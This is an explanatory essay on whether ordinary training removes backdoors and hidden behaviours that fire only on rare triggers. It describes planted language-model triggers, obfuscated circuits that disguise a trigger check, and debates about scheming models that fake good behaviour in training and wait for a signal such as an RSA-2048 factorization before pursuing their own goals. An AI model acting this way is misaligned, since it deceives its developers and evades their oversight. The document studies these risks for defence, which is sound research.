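# The cost of always checking for a trigger: whether training removes a behavior that fires only on rare inputs

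## A hidden behavior and the check it depends on

A neural network can behave one way on almost every input and quite differently on a few rare ones. When somebody has planted the rare behavior on purpose, researchers call it a backdoor. The same pattern could in principle arise unintentionally, and people who study the risks of advanced AI worry about a system that behaves well throughout training and differently once people rely on it. In both cases, something inside the network has to distinguish the rare inputs from the ordinary ones. Because any input might be a rare one, the network seems to need this check every time it runs, which takes extra computation. Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about whether that extra computation is enough to make training remove the hidden behavior.

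In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) trains a language model, a program that predicts how a text continues, to answer questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. For example, the model learns to answer "What is the capital of Peru?" with Lima even if the user says they think it is Quito. In a fraction of the training examples, Khilar puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changes the target answer to agree with the user's guess, right or wrong. The trained model answers Lima without the phrase and Quito with it. Khilar's models still get about 88 percent of ordinary questions right, as they would without this backdoor.

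The example has three parts. The trigger is the property of the input that switches the rare behavior on, here the presence of "Quartz ledger:". The payload is the computation that produces the rare behavior, here agreement with the user's guess. Khilar uses "trigger" and "payload" in roughly this sense. The check is the computation between them that determines, on each input, whether the trigger is present. The check can require more than spotting one word. Khilar's model receives the phrase in four pieces ("Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon), and Khilar also trained it on decoy phrases that share part of the wording but go with honest answers. A check that fired on the shared words alone would have produced wrong answers on the decoys.

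A trigger can be something other than a phrase. The 2022 post *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* gives pseudocode for a program that first runs a test named "is_deployed_in_world". If the result is true, the program pursues a goal of its own. Otherwise it pursues a close stand-in for the goal that its training rewards. The post suggests that the test look for a factorization of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose prime factors nobody has published, because training could hardly set off such a test by accident. The check is one line, and the payload is whatever the program does to pursue its own goal.

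### Layers, features and training

Each layer of a network receives a list of numbers, called activations. It multiplies the list by a table of weights, adds a constant to each result and passes each result through an activation function. A unit is one such result together with the weights that produce it. The best-known activation function, the ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Many language models use smooth relatives of it, such as the GELU and the SiLU, which bend gradually near zero and have no completely flat stretch on the negative side. For an input of −2, the ReLU gives 0, the GELU about −0.05 and the SiLU about −0.24. These small differences matter a good deal for a unit that is supposed to stay off.

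A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". It is usually a direction in activation space, and the further the activations extend along that direction, the more strongly the property is present. A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions, with some interference between them. Researchers call this superposition.

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, used this picture to look inside models that carry real triggers. They studied Gaperon, a family of English-French language models whose developers had planted harmless triggers in the training data. After the words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", for instance, an English text continues in French. Their tool was a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a vector of activations x as a sum of a few directions:

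x ≈ c + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + h₃d₃ + …

Here c is a constant vector, each d is the direction of one feature, and each h measures how strongly that feature is present, with most features at zero on most inputs. Some features picked out the trigger almost perfectly, but switching them off rarely stopped the change of language. Others, in the running total that the layers pass along and add to (the residual stream), controlled the change, and in the best case switching off a selected group of them cut the share of French continuations by 79 percentage points. A third group only tracked the output language after the switch had happened. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) locates the step that combines the trigger's words in the first 10 to 20 percent of the layers. So at least this family of models detects the trigger and produces the behavior through separate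 processes in different places, with an intermediate step connecting the two that is not clearly part of either.

Training sets the weights. It needs a loss, a number that measures how bad the network's output is. For a text predictor this is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. The training distribution is the collection of inputs that the network sees during training, with their frequencies, and the training loss L is the average loss over it. The gradient of L states, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step the other way, over and over:

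new weight = old weight − η × gradient

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. An input's influence on the gradient is in proportion to its frequency. In the data mixture that Antoun and colleagues took as matching Gaperon's pretraining, triggered examples make up roughly 0.02 percent, which is little but was evidently enough. An input with a frequency of zero has no influence at all.

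Most developers add weight decay, a rule that shrinks every weight a little at each step whether or not the loss calls for it:

new weight = (1 − ηλ) × old weight − η × gradient

A weight that affects the loss settles where the gradient and weight decay balance. Weight decay steadily shrinks any weight that doesn't affect the loss. With a learning rate η = 0.0001 and a weight decay coefficient λ = 0.1, both within the usual range for language models, such a weight loses one part in 100,000 per step and halves in about 69,000 steps.

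### One unit as a model of the whole

Most of the questions about the check already arise in a network with a single suspicious unit:

f(x) = g(x) + a·φ(w·x − b)

The output f(x) can stand for the score that a text predictor gives to one possible next word, and g(x) is the score from the rest of the network, which does the ordinary work. The input x is a vector of activations, and w is a vector of weights along the direction that represents the trigger. The sum of the products of their entries, w·x, measures how much of the trigger is present. The number b is a threshold, φ is the activation function, and a sets the size and sign of the effect. The check consists of w, b and φ. The payload here is just the multiplication by a, but in a real network it could be a long computation that φ's output starts.

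Suppose that ordinary inputs give values of w·x between −3 and 3, that an input with the trigger gives 10, and that b = 6 and a = 0.5. On a triggered input the ReLU receives 10 − 6 = 4, so the word's score rises by 2, which multiplies its odds against any other word by e², or about 7.4. On ordinary inputs the ReLU's input is between −9 and −3, so the extra term is exactly zero. The distance by which a triggered input passes the threshold, here 4, is the check's margin. An ordinary input with w·x above 6 would cause a false firing, in which the payload runs with no trigger present. With a smooth activation function, the extra term is not exactly zero on ordinary inputs. At w·x = 0, the SiLU version lowers the score by about 0.007 and the GELU version lowers it by a few billionths. This small output without the trigger is the check's leakage.

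The model leaves out the computation in earlier layers that aligns the trigger with w. In Khilar's example, those layers would have to combine four pieces of text into one signal. For some triggers, this may be most of the computation needed to check for them.

### What the training loss depends on

Suppose training uses only inputs without the trigger. This happens when the makers of a planted backdoor switch to clean data, or when a behavior's trigger never occurs in training at all. Changing a from 0.5 to 50 then leaves every prediction in the ReLU version unchanged, because a is always multiplied by zero. The training loss is the same whether the payload is harmless or disastrous, so the gradient carries no information about the payload.

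*Using predictors in corrigible systems* observes that in an ideal text predictor, any behavior that serves a goal beyond the current prediction would have to appear as a bias in some prediction. A bias on training inputs raises the loss, so gradient descent works against it. But if the predictor is biased only on triggered inputs that never appear in training, the training loss doesn't change.

Unlike the hidden behavior, the check w·x − b is computed on every input, with or without the trigger. *Training Trace Priors and Speed Priors*, which treats networks as circuits of logic gates, describes the decision to misbehave, at its simplest, as a gate that always outputs False in training and True in deployment. The gate and the wiring that feeds it must exist during training, even though the output never changes. If training on ordinary inputs can affect the hidden behavior at all, it probably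 does so through the check.

### The removal argument

The argument that training would use this hold developed in online debates in 2022 and 2023 about deceptive models, which behave well because they detect that they are in training. The 2022 post *Training Trace Priors* observed that such a model needs machinery specifying when and how to defect, and that this machinery is never active during training. The post proposed penalizing parts of a network that training never exercises, and a commenter wondered whether ordinary weight decay might already do this. *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* argued that deceptive programs have to use some of their computation to plan the deception, so a speed prior, a preference for programs that compute less, might select against them.

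By late 2023 the idea was part of a wider debate about how hard AI is to control. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* discusses an essay in which Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argued that gradient descent would detect an AI's secret plan to kill its user and make the plan less likely. In a comment on Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), the researcher Sam Marks partly agreed. He thought gradient-based training probably makes it harder than evolution does for a system to keep cognition that does not help it earn reward in training. But he did not consider such arguments strong evidence against models behaving well in training and then pursuing hidden goals.

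Spelled out, the removal argument has five premises:

1. A behavior that appears only on rare inputs needs a check on every input.
2. The check uses resources, such as running time, weights or room in the activations.
3. That use worsens something that training optimizes.
4. The resulting gradient points towards removing the check.
5. The pressure is strong enough to act within a training run.

If all five hold, ordinary training clears hidden behaviors away without anybody having to find them.

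In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AIs might fake good behavior in training to gain power later, Carlsmith (2023) requires only that such an AI check for a chance to escape or take over "with adequate frequency and accuracy", which could mean less than once per input. He adds that an AI that devotes too much thought to looking for such a chance risks punishment in training, because it is not giving its full capacity to the task.

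Carlsmith distinguishes two ways that checking for the trigger could worsen something that training optimizes. The check may lower the reward, for instance by occupying a unit that could have improved predictions. Or it may leave the reward unchanged, while training still favors networks that use fewer resources among those that perform equally well. Weight decay is a bias of the second kind, at least in that it favors smaller weights.

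The argument needs a separate premise about the direction of the gradient because gradient descent depends only on how small changes to the weights affect the loss. Even if a network without the check would have a lower loss, the first small step towards it might not reduce the loss, or the easiest small improvement might be to keep the check and make it more efficient.

Weight decay that halves the check's weights every 69,000 steps would shrink them by about 2 percent over a further 2,000 training steps.

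## Whether the check has to be a separate computation on every input

The removal argument assumes that a behavior that appears only on rare inputs needs a check on every input. If that is right, a network with a hidden behavior contains some part that runs on every input and gives the same answer throughout training. Adam Jermyn's *Training Trace Priors* proposes penalizing networks for having such parts. Jermyn and his commenters found several ways around the penalty. Most of these are also problems for the assumption, because they describe hidden behaviors that don't need a separate check that gives the same answer throughout training.

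### Penalizing gates that never change

Jermyn's circuits consist of logic gates that output 0 or 1. He runs a circuit on the training inputs and records the fraction pᵢ of inputs on which gate i outputs 1. In the simplest version of his proposal, each circuit gets a score, and training should favor circuits with higher scores:

score = exp( Σᵢ H(pᵢ) ), with H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The entropy H is largest when the two outputs are equally common. A gate that outputs 1 half the time doubles the score, while a gate whose output never changes leaves it the same. A check that outputs "no trigger" on every training input therefore halves the score, compared with a circuit of the same size whose gates all vary. Extra varying gates also raise the score, so Jermyn adds that the rule needs a separate preference for small circuits.

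Many useful gates also fire rarely. A gate that outputs 1 on one input in a thousand multiplies the score by only 1.008, so under the rule it scores almost the same as a gate that never fires. Jermyn's example is an image classifier that gets many pictures of cats and few of dogs. The natural design has separate parts for the two animals, and the rule would penalize that design for its dog part. He worried that strong pressure to perform well might then push circuits to scramble their calculations to satisfy the rule.

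His patch replaces the entropy with a term that is large only near the extremes:

score = exp( −Σᵢ [ pᵢᵐ + (1 − pᵢ)ᵐ ] )

With m = 20, the bracket is 1 for a constant gate, about 0.12 for a gate that fires on a tenth of inputs, and close to 0 for one that fires on half of them. Jermyn wanted the penalty to vanish once a gate has given each output at least q times in N training inputs. A gate that fired q times contributes about e^(−mq/N), so m has to be a few times N/q. In the post, m grows only logarithmically, which would make it far too small. For a million inputs and q = 10, setting m to 300,000 gives a penalty of 1 to a gate that never fired, 0.74 to a gate that fired once and 0.05 to a gate that fired ten times. The dog detector would therefore avoid nearly all of the penalty once it had fired on about ten dogs in training.

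Even when the patch works as intended, the pressure is weak. One constant gate lowers the score by a factor of e, or about 1.4 bits. Jermyn claimed only "a few bits" for the whole approach.

A commenter also doubted that the idea carries over from circuits to neural networks. Suppose a network is trained only on photos of dogs and should learn to answer "dog" every time. A search over circuits would quickly find a constant wire. A neural network starts with random weights, so its units' outputs vary arbitrarily, and training has to quiet many of them while the penalty pushes them to keep varying. If training eventually finds an arrangement that satisfies both pressures, honest and deceptive networks will have incurred the same penalty, so it no longer separates them. Jermyn agreed that this breaks the entropy version and preferred the patch for that reason. The commenter replied that counting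 whether each unit has fired q times gives gradient descent no signal to follow. Jermyn had in mind strengthening a unit's outgoing weights the first q times it is active and the first q times it is inactive. The commenter also raised evolutionary search, and Jermyn agreed that it would be cleaner.

### A dedicated check

Some networks do appear to check for a planted trigger with a separate computation. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) reproduced an attack that made a face-recognition network identify anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one chosen person. The network identified 97.8 percent of ordinary faces correctly, and the trigger worked every time. In one of the later layers, some units were silent on ordinary faces and became active when the sunglasses appeared. The researchers removed units from that layer, starting with those least active on ordinary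 images. By the time ordinary accuracy had fallen by about 4 percent, the trigger no longer worked at all. The same procedure cut the success rate of a noise trigger in a speech recognizer from 77 to 13 percent, and that of a sticky note on traffic signs from 98 to 35 percent.

The AI company Anthropic studied language models that researchers had trained to write vulnerable code or insult the user when a trigger appears. A weighted sum of the activations revealed whether a prompt would set off the bad behavior, so these models compute something close to an explicit yes-or-no answer. The units that compute this answer may also do other things.

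A dedicated check takes up weights and computation on every input, whether or not the trigger is present, because an ordinary layer carries out all its multiplications even when the result is zero. The burden may still be small in practice. Liu and colleagues found that some units in their networks responded to neither ordinary nor triggered inputs, so the trigger probably used spare capacity.

### A check made of busy parts

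A commenter on Jermyn's post described a way to make every unit look useful. It uses two copies of the network, one computing the normal values and the other computing their opposites, with the roles assigned at random for each input. The output layer discards the opposites. A check whose answer is always "no" now outputs 0 on half of the inputs and 1 on the other half, as does every other gate, so the entropy rule penalizes none of them.

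This trick doubles the size of the network, so a preference for small circuits would count against it, as Jermyn pointed out. Looking at gates in pairs would also reveal it, since a gate and its mirror image never give the same output. He was more worried about disguises that need only a few extra gates.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give an example that is harder to catch, which they credit to Thomas Read. With four inputs that are each 0 or 1, and with products standing for AND, the two formulas are:

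ordinary: f = x₄x₃

altered: f* = ((x₁ OR x₄x₂)x₂ OR x₄x₃)x₃

The two formulas agree on 15 of the 16 possible inputs and differ only on the trigger, 1, 1, 1, 0. When x₄ is 1, each stage of the altered formula passes on the latest variable. When x₄ is 0, the same gates track whether every variable so far has been 1. The formula extends to any number of variables, and at any length, each of the four combinations of values a gate can receive occurs on at least one in eight possible inputs. With 20 variables, no gate appears unused, even though the altered formula misbehaves on only about one input in a million.

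Disguising the check defeats a penalty on unused gates, but it makes the circuit larger. With 20 inputs, the ordinary formula needs one gate, a plain version with a separate check needs 20, and the disguised version needs 54, all of which run on every input. The extra gates are active but not useful, and any pressure towards smaller circuits would still count against them.

The size difference can disappear in theory. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, Christiano and colleagues prove that an attacker can build two circuits, one with a trigger and one without, that no efficient procedure can tell apart, even when given the triggering input. The circuit with the trigger therefore can't be reliably larger, because counting gates would then tell them apart. However, the clean circuit is also scrambled, which makes it much larger than its task requires. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary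 training is unlikely to produce their construction, but they find it much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in a looser sense.

Liu and colleagues showed that trained networks can use the same units for ordinary and triggered inputs. They trained a network on ordinary data, removed its silent units, and trained the smaller network again with triggered examples added. Then they put the missing units back with lower biases so that they stayed silent as decoys. In the speech and traffic-sign networks, ordinary and triggered inputs now activated the same 3 to 15 percent of units in the layer the researchers examined. In the face recognizer, removing the least active units brought ordinary accuracy below 23 percent before the trigger failed. The researchers suggest that a trigger may not need its own units, because it can work through how strongly a unit fires or by suppressing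 units that ordinary inputs activate.

Sharing may have slightly reduced these networks' ordinary accuracy. It was 97.4 percent on faces, 98.8 percent on speech and 82.0 percent on traffic signs, compared with 97.8, 99.0 and 84.9 percent for the versions with dedicated trigger units. It's hard to know how much of the drop came from sharing, because the procedure also left fewer working units for the ordinary task.

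A check that shares parts with the rest of the network can still add computation on every input, but only the extra amount that the trigger adds to parts the network would have anyway. Removing those parts would hurt ordinary performance. A commenter on Jermyn's post called a circuit that is both useful and deceptive the "somewhat scarier" possibility. He was still hopeful, because separately trained networks tend to be connected by paths along which the loss stays low, so an equally good honest network may be within reach. He admitted that it was an open question whether gradient descent would go there.

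### A check that moves

Another problem, which Jermyn considered "very big", is that a circuit might run its check in a different place depending on the input. A gate that holds the check on one input would do something else on the next, and its record over all of training would look normal. He thought this would take only a little extra complexity.

The discussion of weight decay depended on this point. The commenter who had suggested weight decay in place of Jermyn's penalty thought it would work even better with L1 regularization, which subtracts a fixed amount from each weight at every step instead of a fixed proportion, so useless weights reach exactly zero. Jermyn replied that weights might contribute on some inputs and not others. If the input determines where the check happens, no particular set of weights is responsible for it, even though the check is never true during training.

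The commenter replied that this only moves the problem, because something still has to compute the location from the input, and weight decay would shrink the weights that do so. He also asked why training would build many copies of a check and a mechanism for choosing among them, since these add weight without improving predictions.

Moving the check around the network protects it only if the parts it uses are also useful for something else. If a network had ten separate checks and used a different one each time, all ten would output "no" throughout training, none would affect the loss, and weight decay would shrink them all. The protection comes from sharing parts with other computations, and moving the check only spreads that sharing over more of the network.

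Jermyn answered with an example in which the sharing arises without anything in the network having been built to hide the test. An interpreter is a program that reads another program line by line and carries out each instruction. A deep network could learn to be an unrolled interpreter, with a stack of similar blocks that each execute one line of a program, written in a language that develops during training. This might be useful for ordinary tasks because it allows loops and conditions. Suppose the program uses two lines for each word of the prompt and then runs the line that tests for the trigger. With a five-word prompt, the loop fills ten blocks and the test runs in block 11. With an eight-word prompt, the test runs in block 17, and block 11 handles part of the loop.

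This also answers the commenter's question about why training would keep the machinery, since the interpreter is useful on ordinary inputs. The test still takes up one block on every input, which matters if the program is short of blocks. The program's text also has to be stored somewhere, including the lines for the payload. Those lines never run during training, so any weights that store only them would be exposed to weight decay, even if the interpreter hides the check.

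Current language models don't seem to work much like this, at least within a single pass through their layers. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) tested whether problems with more steps use more layers, as one would expect if a network ran a loop for longer on harder problems. In the models it examined, the depth of computation didn't depend on a problem's difficulty or number of steps, and later steps in arithmetic didn't use deeper layers. This is evidence against a general interpreter, but a network could contain a small one that those tests didn't exercise, and later models may differ.

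### One algorithm and an unfamiliar input

Another commenter questioned whether a hidden behavior needs a check at all. He gave the example of a model that learns addition from problems like 1 + 3 = 4, 3 + 7 = 10 and 2 + 5 = 7, where both numbers have one digit and the smaller comes first. If the model is later asked for 10 + 2, it answers 12, even though it never had to add a two-digit number or a descending pair in training. The algorithm it already learned gives this answer, so nothing new needs to switch on. He suggested that deceptive behavior might arise in the same way, when a successful algorithm is applied to the right kind of input.

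In such a case, checking for the trigger takes no computation beyond the algorithm itself, and training can't remove the hidden behavior without changing something that produces good answers. Jermyn accepted the point and said the approach depends on finding the right definition of a hidden behavior.

How far this applies probably depends on the trigger. An arbitrary phrase like Khilar's "Quartz ledger:" has nothing to do with answering questions about capitals, so no natural extension of question answering would react to it. Planted triggers like this are therefore a poor guide to behaviors that don't need a separate check. A system that plans is a more plausible candidate for such behavior. If it predicts the results of its possible actions and picks the one that best serves its goal, the same procedure could produce good work in training and something else when the predictions change,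 without separately checking whether it is in training.

But the predictions have to be accurate enough to tell the two situations apart. Carlsmith expects this to be difficult, and to take quite a bit of extra checking, for models not far above human level if people monitor them closely and set traps with fake opportunities. A planner without an explicit check would then still do extra work to recognize when deviating is safe.

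### Repeating the test or storing the answer

Even a real check doesn't have to run in full on every input. Christiano and colleagues study decision trees, which test one input value at a time and follow a branch based on the result until they reach an answer. Suppose the trigger is one particular pattern of 20 values, each 0 or 1, and the inputs are random. Half of the inputs fail the first test and need no more checking, half of the rest fail the second, and so on. Inputs go through about two tests on average, and only about one in a million passes all 20.

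A rare behavior in a tree therefore requires the triggered input to follow a deep path. For trees that aren't too large, this gives Christiano and colleagues a simple defense: reject any input that ends up unusually deep. In a tree with 1,000 possible endpoints, at most about one random input in 1,000 can reach a depth of 20 or more. Standard network layers do the same multiplications on every input, so they have no such early exit. So the whole check runs every time partly because of how people build networks.

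Carlsmith distinguishes a test that a scheming model may have to repeat from a conclusion that it could reach once and store. The model could store the conclusion that it should perform well in training, or derive it again whenever its ordinary reasoning calls for it. But it seems to need to check repeatedly whether the time has come to act against its developers. Carlsmith adds in a footnote that a stored conclusion may take up space in the model's weights, much as a goal does, and that gradient descent might keep the conclusion and discard the goal that led to it. A model with an external memory could store the conclusion there, though he suspects this would have a similar drawback.

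The same distinction limits how much computation a network can save when checking for the trigger. Once a trigger has appeared, the network can keep that result in its activations for the rest of the text, or in a memory if it has one, and doesn't have to detect the trigger again. But during training on inputs without the trigger, the result is always "no". If the network stored this result permanently in its weights, it would lose the hidden behavior, so some part of the check has to depend on the input for as long as the behavior survives.

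## The cost in running time

Checking for a trigger takes time on every input, so training that favored faster programs would also favor dropping a check whose answer never changes. The term for such a preference, "speed prior", comes from Schmidhuber (2002), who wanted a better account of which data to expect than simplicity alone provides. A simplicity measure treats data as probable if a short program generates them, even if that program takes extremely long to run. Schmidhuber's Speed Prior also penalizes slow computation. All the data that take more than about n steps to compute have a total probability of about 1/n, so the total for data that take over a million steps is about one millionth. Writers on AI safety use the term more loosely, for any preference for faster programs.

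### An honest program and a deceptive one

The program with the "is_deployed_in_world" test comes from Yonadav Shavit's *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, where Shavit compares it with an honest program. Shavit treats training as a search through short programs. When two programs perform equally well, training picks the one it favors on other grounds, which here are description length c (how much it takes to write the program down) and running time t. The honest program works out a stand-in for the goal that training rewards and then searches for the action that serves it best. The deceptive program contains all of this, plus the test and a goal of its own. In slightly simplified notation:

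c(honest) = c(stand-in) + c(search) + c(knowledge)

c(deceptive) = c(stand-in) + c(search) + c(knowledge) + c(own goal) + c(test)

t(honest) = t(stand-in) + t(search)

t(deceptive) = t(stand-in) + t(search) + t(test)

The deceptive program is longer by c(own goal) + c(test) and slower by t(test). Its own goal adds length but no time, because the program never acts on that goal in training. Shavit concludes that the program loses on both counts, "albeit barely", and that this kind of deception won't arise naturally in training. Because it loses on both, the result doesn't depend on how training trades length against time.

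Shavit also considers a deceptive program without a deployment test. It starts from a very simple goal of its own, reasons on every input that it has to do well in training to pursue that goal later, and then works out what training rewards. This program can be shorter than the honest one because it doesn't store the stand-in goal. But it is much slower, so which program training selects depends on how strongly training favors speed over simplicity. Shavit guesses that storing a fact usually adds less to the total penalty than rediscovering it, because a search also has to consider wrong candidates, but calls this intuition vague. If that is right, a speed prior works best against programs that rederive their whole plan each time. A program with a stored goal and a quick test avoids most of the penalty.

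Shavit acknowledges a large limitation of the comparison, which is that it covers only programs that training would pick for their length and speed. A network might instead acquire a goal of its own early in training and then act to protect it, and by then a slight disadvantage in speed may not matter much. A commenter also doubted that a trained network would contain a general search procedure into which any goal could be slotted. Shavit replied that the argument gets stronger if goals are large piles of heuristics, because a second pile takes more space. That strengthens the case on length, but the difference in running time is still the time needed for one test.

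### The factors of RSA-2048

Shavit's example of a trigger that training could hardly set off comes from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* quotes his original version. Suppose developers train a second model, an adversary, to find inputs that make the first model misbehave, and penalize the first model for each one. If the adversary could find every such input, the first model would learn to behave well everywhere. Christiano imagines a model that behaves badly only when it sees the solution to a puzzle such as factoring RSA-2048. Even an adversary that understands this model perfectly can't produce a triggering input without factoring the number. The model would pass every test, then misbehave once somebody published the factors.

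A proposed solution to the puzzle is easy to check, although finding one is hard. Each factor has about 309 digits and fits in 32 words of 32 bits. Multiplying the two factors by the school method takes 32 × 32 = 1,024 word multiplications, which an ordinary processor finishes in about a microsecond. The program also needs 256 bytes to store RSA-2048 for comparison. It can skip the multiplication if the input contains no long numbers. A neural network would do this arithmetic much less efficiently, but the example supports Shavit's "barely".

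A penalty on running time would apply to the check for a trigger on every ordinary input, even if nobody knows what the check looks for. An adversary, by contrast, has to find the trigger before training can penalize the behavior. This difference explains much of the interest in speed priors.

However, a test that runs this quickly may not be very useful to the model. Carlsmith points out that a scheming AI that waits for an extremely obvious signal may wait too long. By the time the signal comes, if it ever does, the AI may have helped its developers close off its opportunities. A test that recognizes ordinary opportunities would be more useful but would probably take longer to run. The RSA-2048 example therefore gives something like a lower limit on the running time of a reliable test, and a model that planned to act on its own goals might need a much slower one.

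### Hubinger's case for and against

Shavit developed the comparison in conversations with the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, whose *Musings on the Speed Prior* gives arguments on both sides. It starts from a proposal to penalize computation time in a model that reports what another model knows, in the hope that looking up the answer would be faster than simulating what a human would conclude. The argument that such a penalty would also discourage deception is that deceiving takes an extra step. Both kinds of model have to work out how to do well in training, but the deceptive one also has to work out that it should.

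Hubinger had three objections. A pure speed prior leads to lookup tables that memorize every answer, so a usable one must also favor simplicity, and it is hard to know whether the honest program's extra speed outweighs its extra length. Memory also weakens the argument, because a model that has stored what training rewards only has to look it up. Finally, the model might itself search for an algorithm to solve each problem. Training that favors speed could produce a fast search, which would probably find simple algorithms because they are easy to reach, and simple algorithms may be the deceptive ones.

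Speed priors may also make models generalize badly. Hubinger's example is a simulation of perfect spheres bouncing around in a box. If the spheres only ever hit their close neighbors during training, a fast program won't check other pairs for collisions. With 100 spheres there are 4,950 pairs, but if each sphere has six neighbors, a program that checks only neighbors tests 300. It would do its collision tests about sixteen times faster, but it would miss collisions once the spheres mixed.

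This example shows a problem with removing triggers by penalizing running time. The tests on distant pairs always return "no collision" during training, just as a trigger check always returns "no trigger", so a speed prior removes both, although only the trigger check is harmful. Jermyn's penalty on constant gates had a similar difficulty with rare dogs. More varied training data would help, because distant spheres would sometimes collide and the general program's extra tests would then improve its results.

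Hubinger also discusses double descent, in which a network's performance on new data can get worse around the size at which it just fits the training data, then improve as the network grows further. Choosing the smallest network that fits would therefore lead to poor performance on new data. But a commenter noted that these experiments usually vary the width of the layers, which hardly changes how long a network takes to run if hardware can process a layer in parallel. Hubinger similarly replied that one could penalize depth instead, since networks with quite different ratios of width to depth perform about equally well.

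Hubinger ended up leaning towards skepticism, but thought favoring speed would probably increase safety if it didn't make models much less competitive. Hubinger had hoped that counting the gates in a circuit might strike the right balance between speed and simplicity without any tuning. In a later online debate, Hubinger no longer believed this would get rid of deceptive models and was looking to experiments for an answer.

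### Ten steps out of 10,000

Carlsmith compares the scheming model's disadvantage in speed with its possible advantage in simplicity, using a hypothetical network with 1,000 layers that can carry out at most 10,000 steps in sequence on each input. If a scheming model needs ten of those steps to decide to play along with training, and can't start on its task until it has decided, it loses 0.1 percent of the computation that could have gone into the task. The scheming model may have a simpler goal, but Carlsmith estimates that representing a concept such as honesty takes at most a millionth, or 0.0001 percent, of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model. In percentage terms, the time disadvantage is 1,000 times larger than the simplicity advantage, and he finds it strange to expect training to favor the smaller saving.

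But percentages of time and percentages of parameters aren't in the same units, and the conclusion depends on how they are converted. In priors like Schmidhuber's, doubling a program's running time lowers its probability about as much as adding one bit to its length. Running 0.1 percent longer is then equivalent to adding log₂(1.001), or about 0.0014 bits. If each parameter held just one bit of information that the program needed, saving a million parameters would save a million bits, so this conversion strongly favors the simpler goal. There is no obvious reason to expect gradient descent to follow either this conversion or a direct comparison of percentages, and Carlsmith calls his calculation "very initial and hazy".

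His ten steps also include deciding to play along, but not checking whether the time has come to stop. He expects this check to be harder when developers watch the model closely. *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* makes the related point that testing for deception during training increases the computation deception requires, because the deceptive program also has to avoid the tests. If checking takes 50 steps, the same calculation gives 0.5 percent.

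Parallel computation, by contrast, lowers the estimate of 0.1 percent. That estimate treats ten steps out of 10,000 as one layer out of 1,000, so it assumes that scheming takes up a whole layer while the rest of the network is idle. In the one-unit model f(x) = g(x) + a·φ(w·x − b), the rest of the network computes g(x) while the check computes φ, and the two results are combined only at the end. If a check uses 10 of a layer's 10,000 dimensions for ten steps, its share of the computation is 0.1 percent × 10/10,000, or 0.0001 percent, which happens to equal Carlsmith's figure for the simplicity advantage.

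The model can check for the trigger while it works on the task, because its ordinary answer doesn't depend on the check when the trigger is absent. Carlsmith assumes that the model has to decide to play along before it knows what to optimize. If so, that decision can't run alongside the task. He says he isn't sure how the estimate applies to models that can do this reasoning in parallel or remember the decision.

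Even the larger figure may not matter. Training has what Carlsmith calls slack when small differences in efficiency have little effect on which model it produces. He thinks a difference of 0.1 percent could easily disappear in the noise from other choices, such as when developers stop training or how much reasoning they let a model write out. He still guesses that the disadvantage in speed outweighs the advantage in simplicity, but he finds neither argument very strong.

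### Networks of fixed size and speed

In the online debate with Hubinger, a critic raised a more basic objection. Training a neural network adjusts the numbers in a circuit whose structure, size and running time the developers have already fixed, rather than searching through programs of different lengths and speeds. The critic argued that a speed prior over programs therefore couldn't be used to predict what training finds. Hubinger answered that it is easy to restrict the analysis to programs of a fixed size. The critic asked for an example, and the two didn't settle the point.

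As far as gradient descent is concerned, the critic is right about running time. Suppose a layer takes 4,096 activations and computes 16,384 units from them. That requires about 67 million multiplications, whatever the weights are. One of those units might be a check, which accounts for 4,096 of the multiplications. Setting all its weights to zero would remove the check and save no time. If t(θ) is the running time of a network with weights θ, then t is constant, and its gradient is zero:

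∂t/∂θ = 0

The training loss also usually has no term for time. So in Shavit's comparison, the test adds t(test) to the running time, but ordinary training does not penalize it.

This objection is weaker against Carlsmith's estimate, which doesn't depend on training penalizing running time. Extra reasoning can also hurt a model by using steps that would otherwise have improved the result. In a network with a fixed number of layers, a check that occupies a step the task needs makes the predictions slightly worse, which raises the loss. The effect depends on whether the network has steps to spare. A network that finishes its useful work in layer 30 of 40 can run a check in the remaining layers without raising the loss, as long as the payload can still change the output from there.

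### How developers put a price on time

Developers do pay for running time, even when gradient descent doesn't. Shavit's argument for why a speed prior exists in practice starts from a budget. Suppose developers can afford T runs of a network in total and let it run k times on each training example. They get T/k examples. If they let the network run once more on each, they lose

T/k − T/(k+1) = T/(k(k+1))

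examples. With a budget of a million runs, going from nine runs per example to ten reduces the number of examples from about 111,000 to 100,000. Developers therefore have a reason to keep the number of runs low.

This pressure affects the size of the time budget, but gradient descent can still use all the time within it. Shavit suggests starting with few runs of the network and adding more only until the model performs well, so that little time remains for anything else. Paul Colognese's *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* notes that this works only if the steps are small. Suppose an honest program needs 3.2 runs. Three runs are too few, so the developers settle on four, which leaves 0.8 runs, or 20 percent of the available time, unused. That is 200 times Carlsmith's estimate for the decision to scheme. A smaller network would allow finer steps, but it might not learn the task.

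A fixed limit must also allow enough computation for the hardest inputs, which leaves room for a check on easier ones. If some inputs need all ten runs and others need only two, the program has eight spare runs on the easy inputs in which to check for a trigger without exceeding the limit. Colognese therefore distinguishes a maximum speed prior, which favors programs with less computation available on any one input, from an average-case speed prior, which favors programs that use less on average over the training distribution. An average-case prior would penalize a check on easy inputs too, but it requires a program that can stop early.

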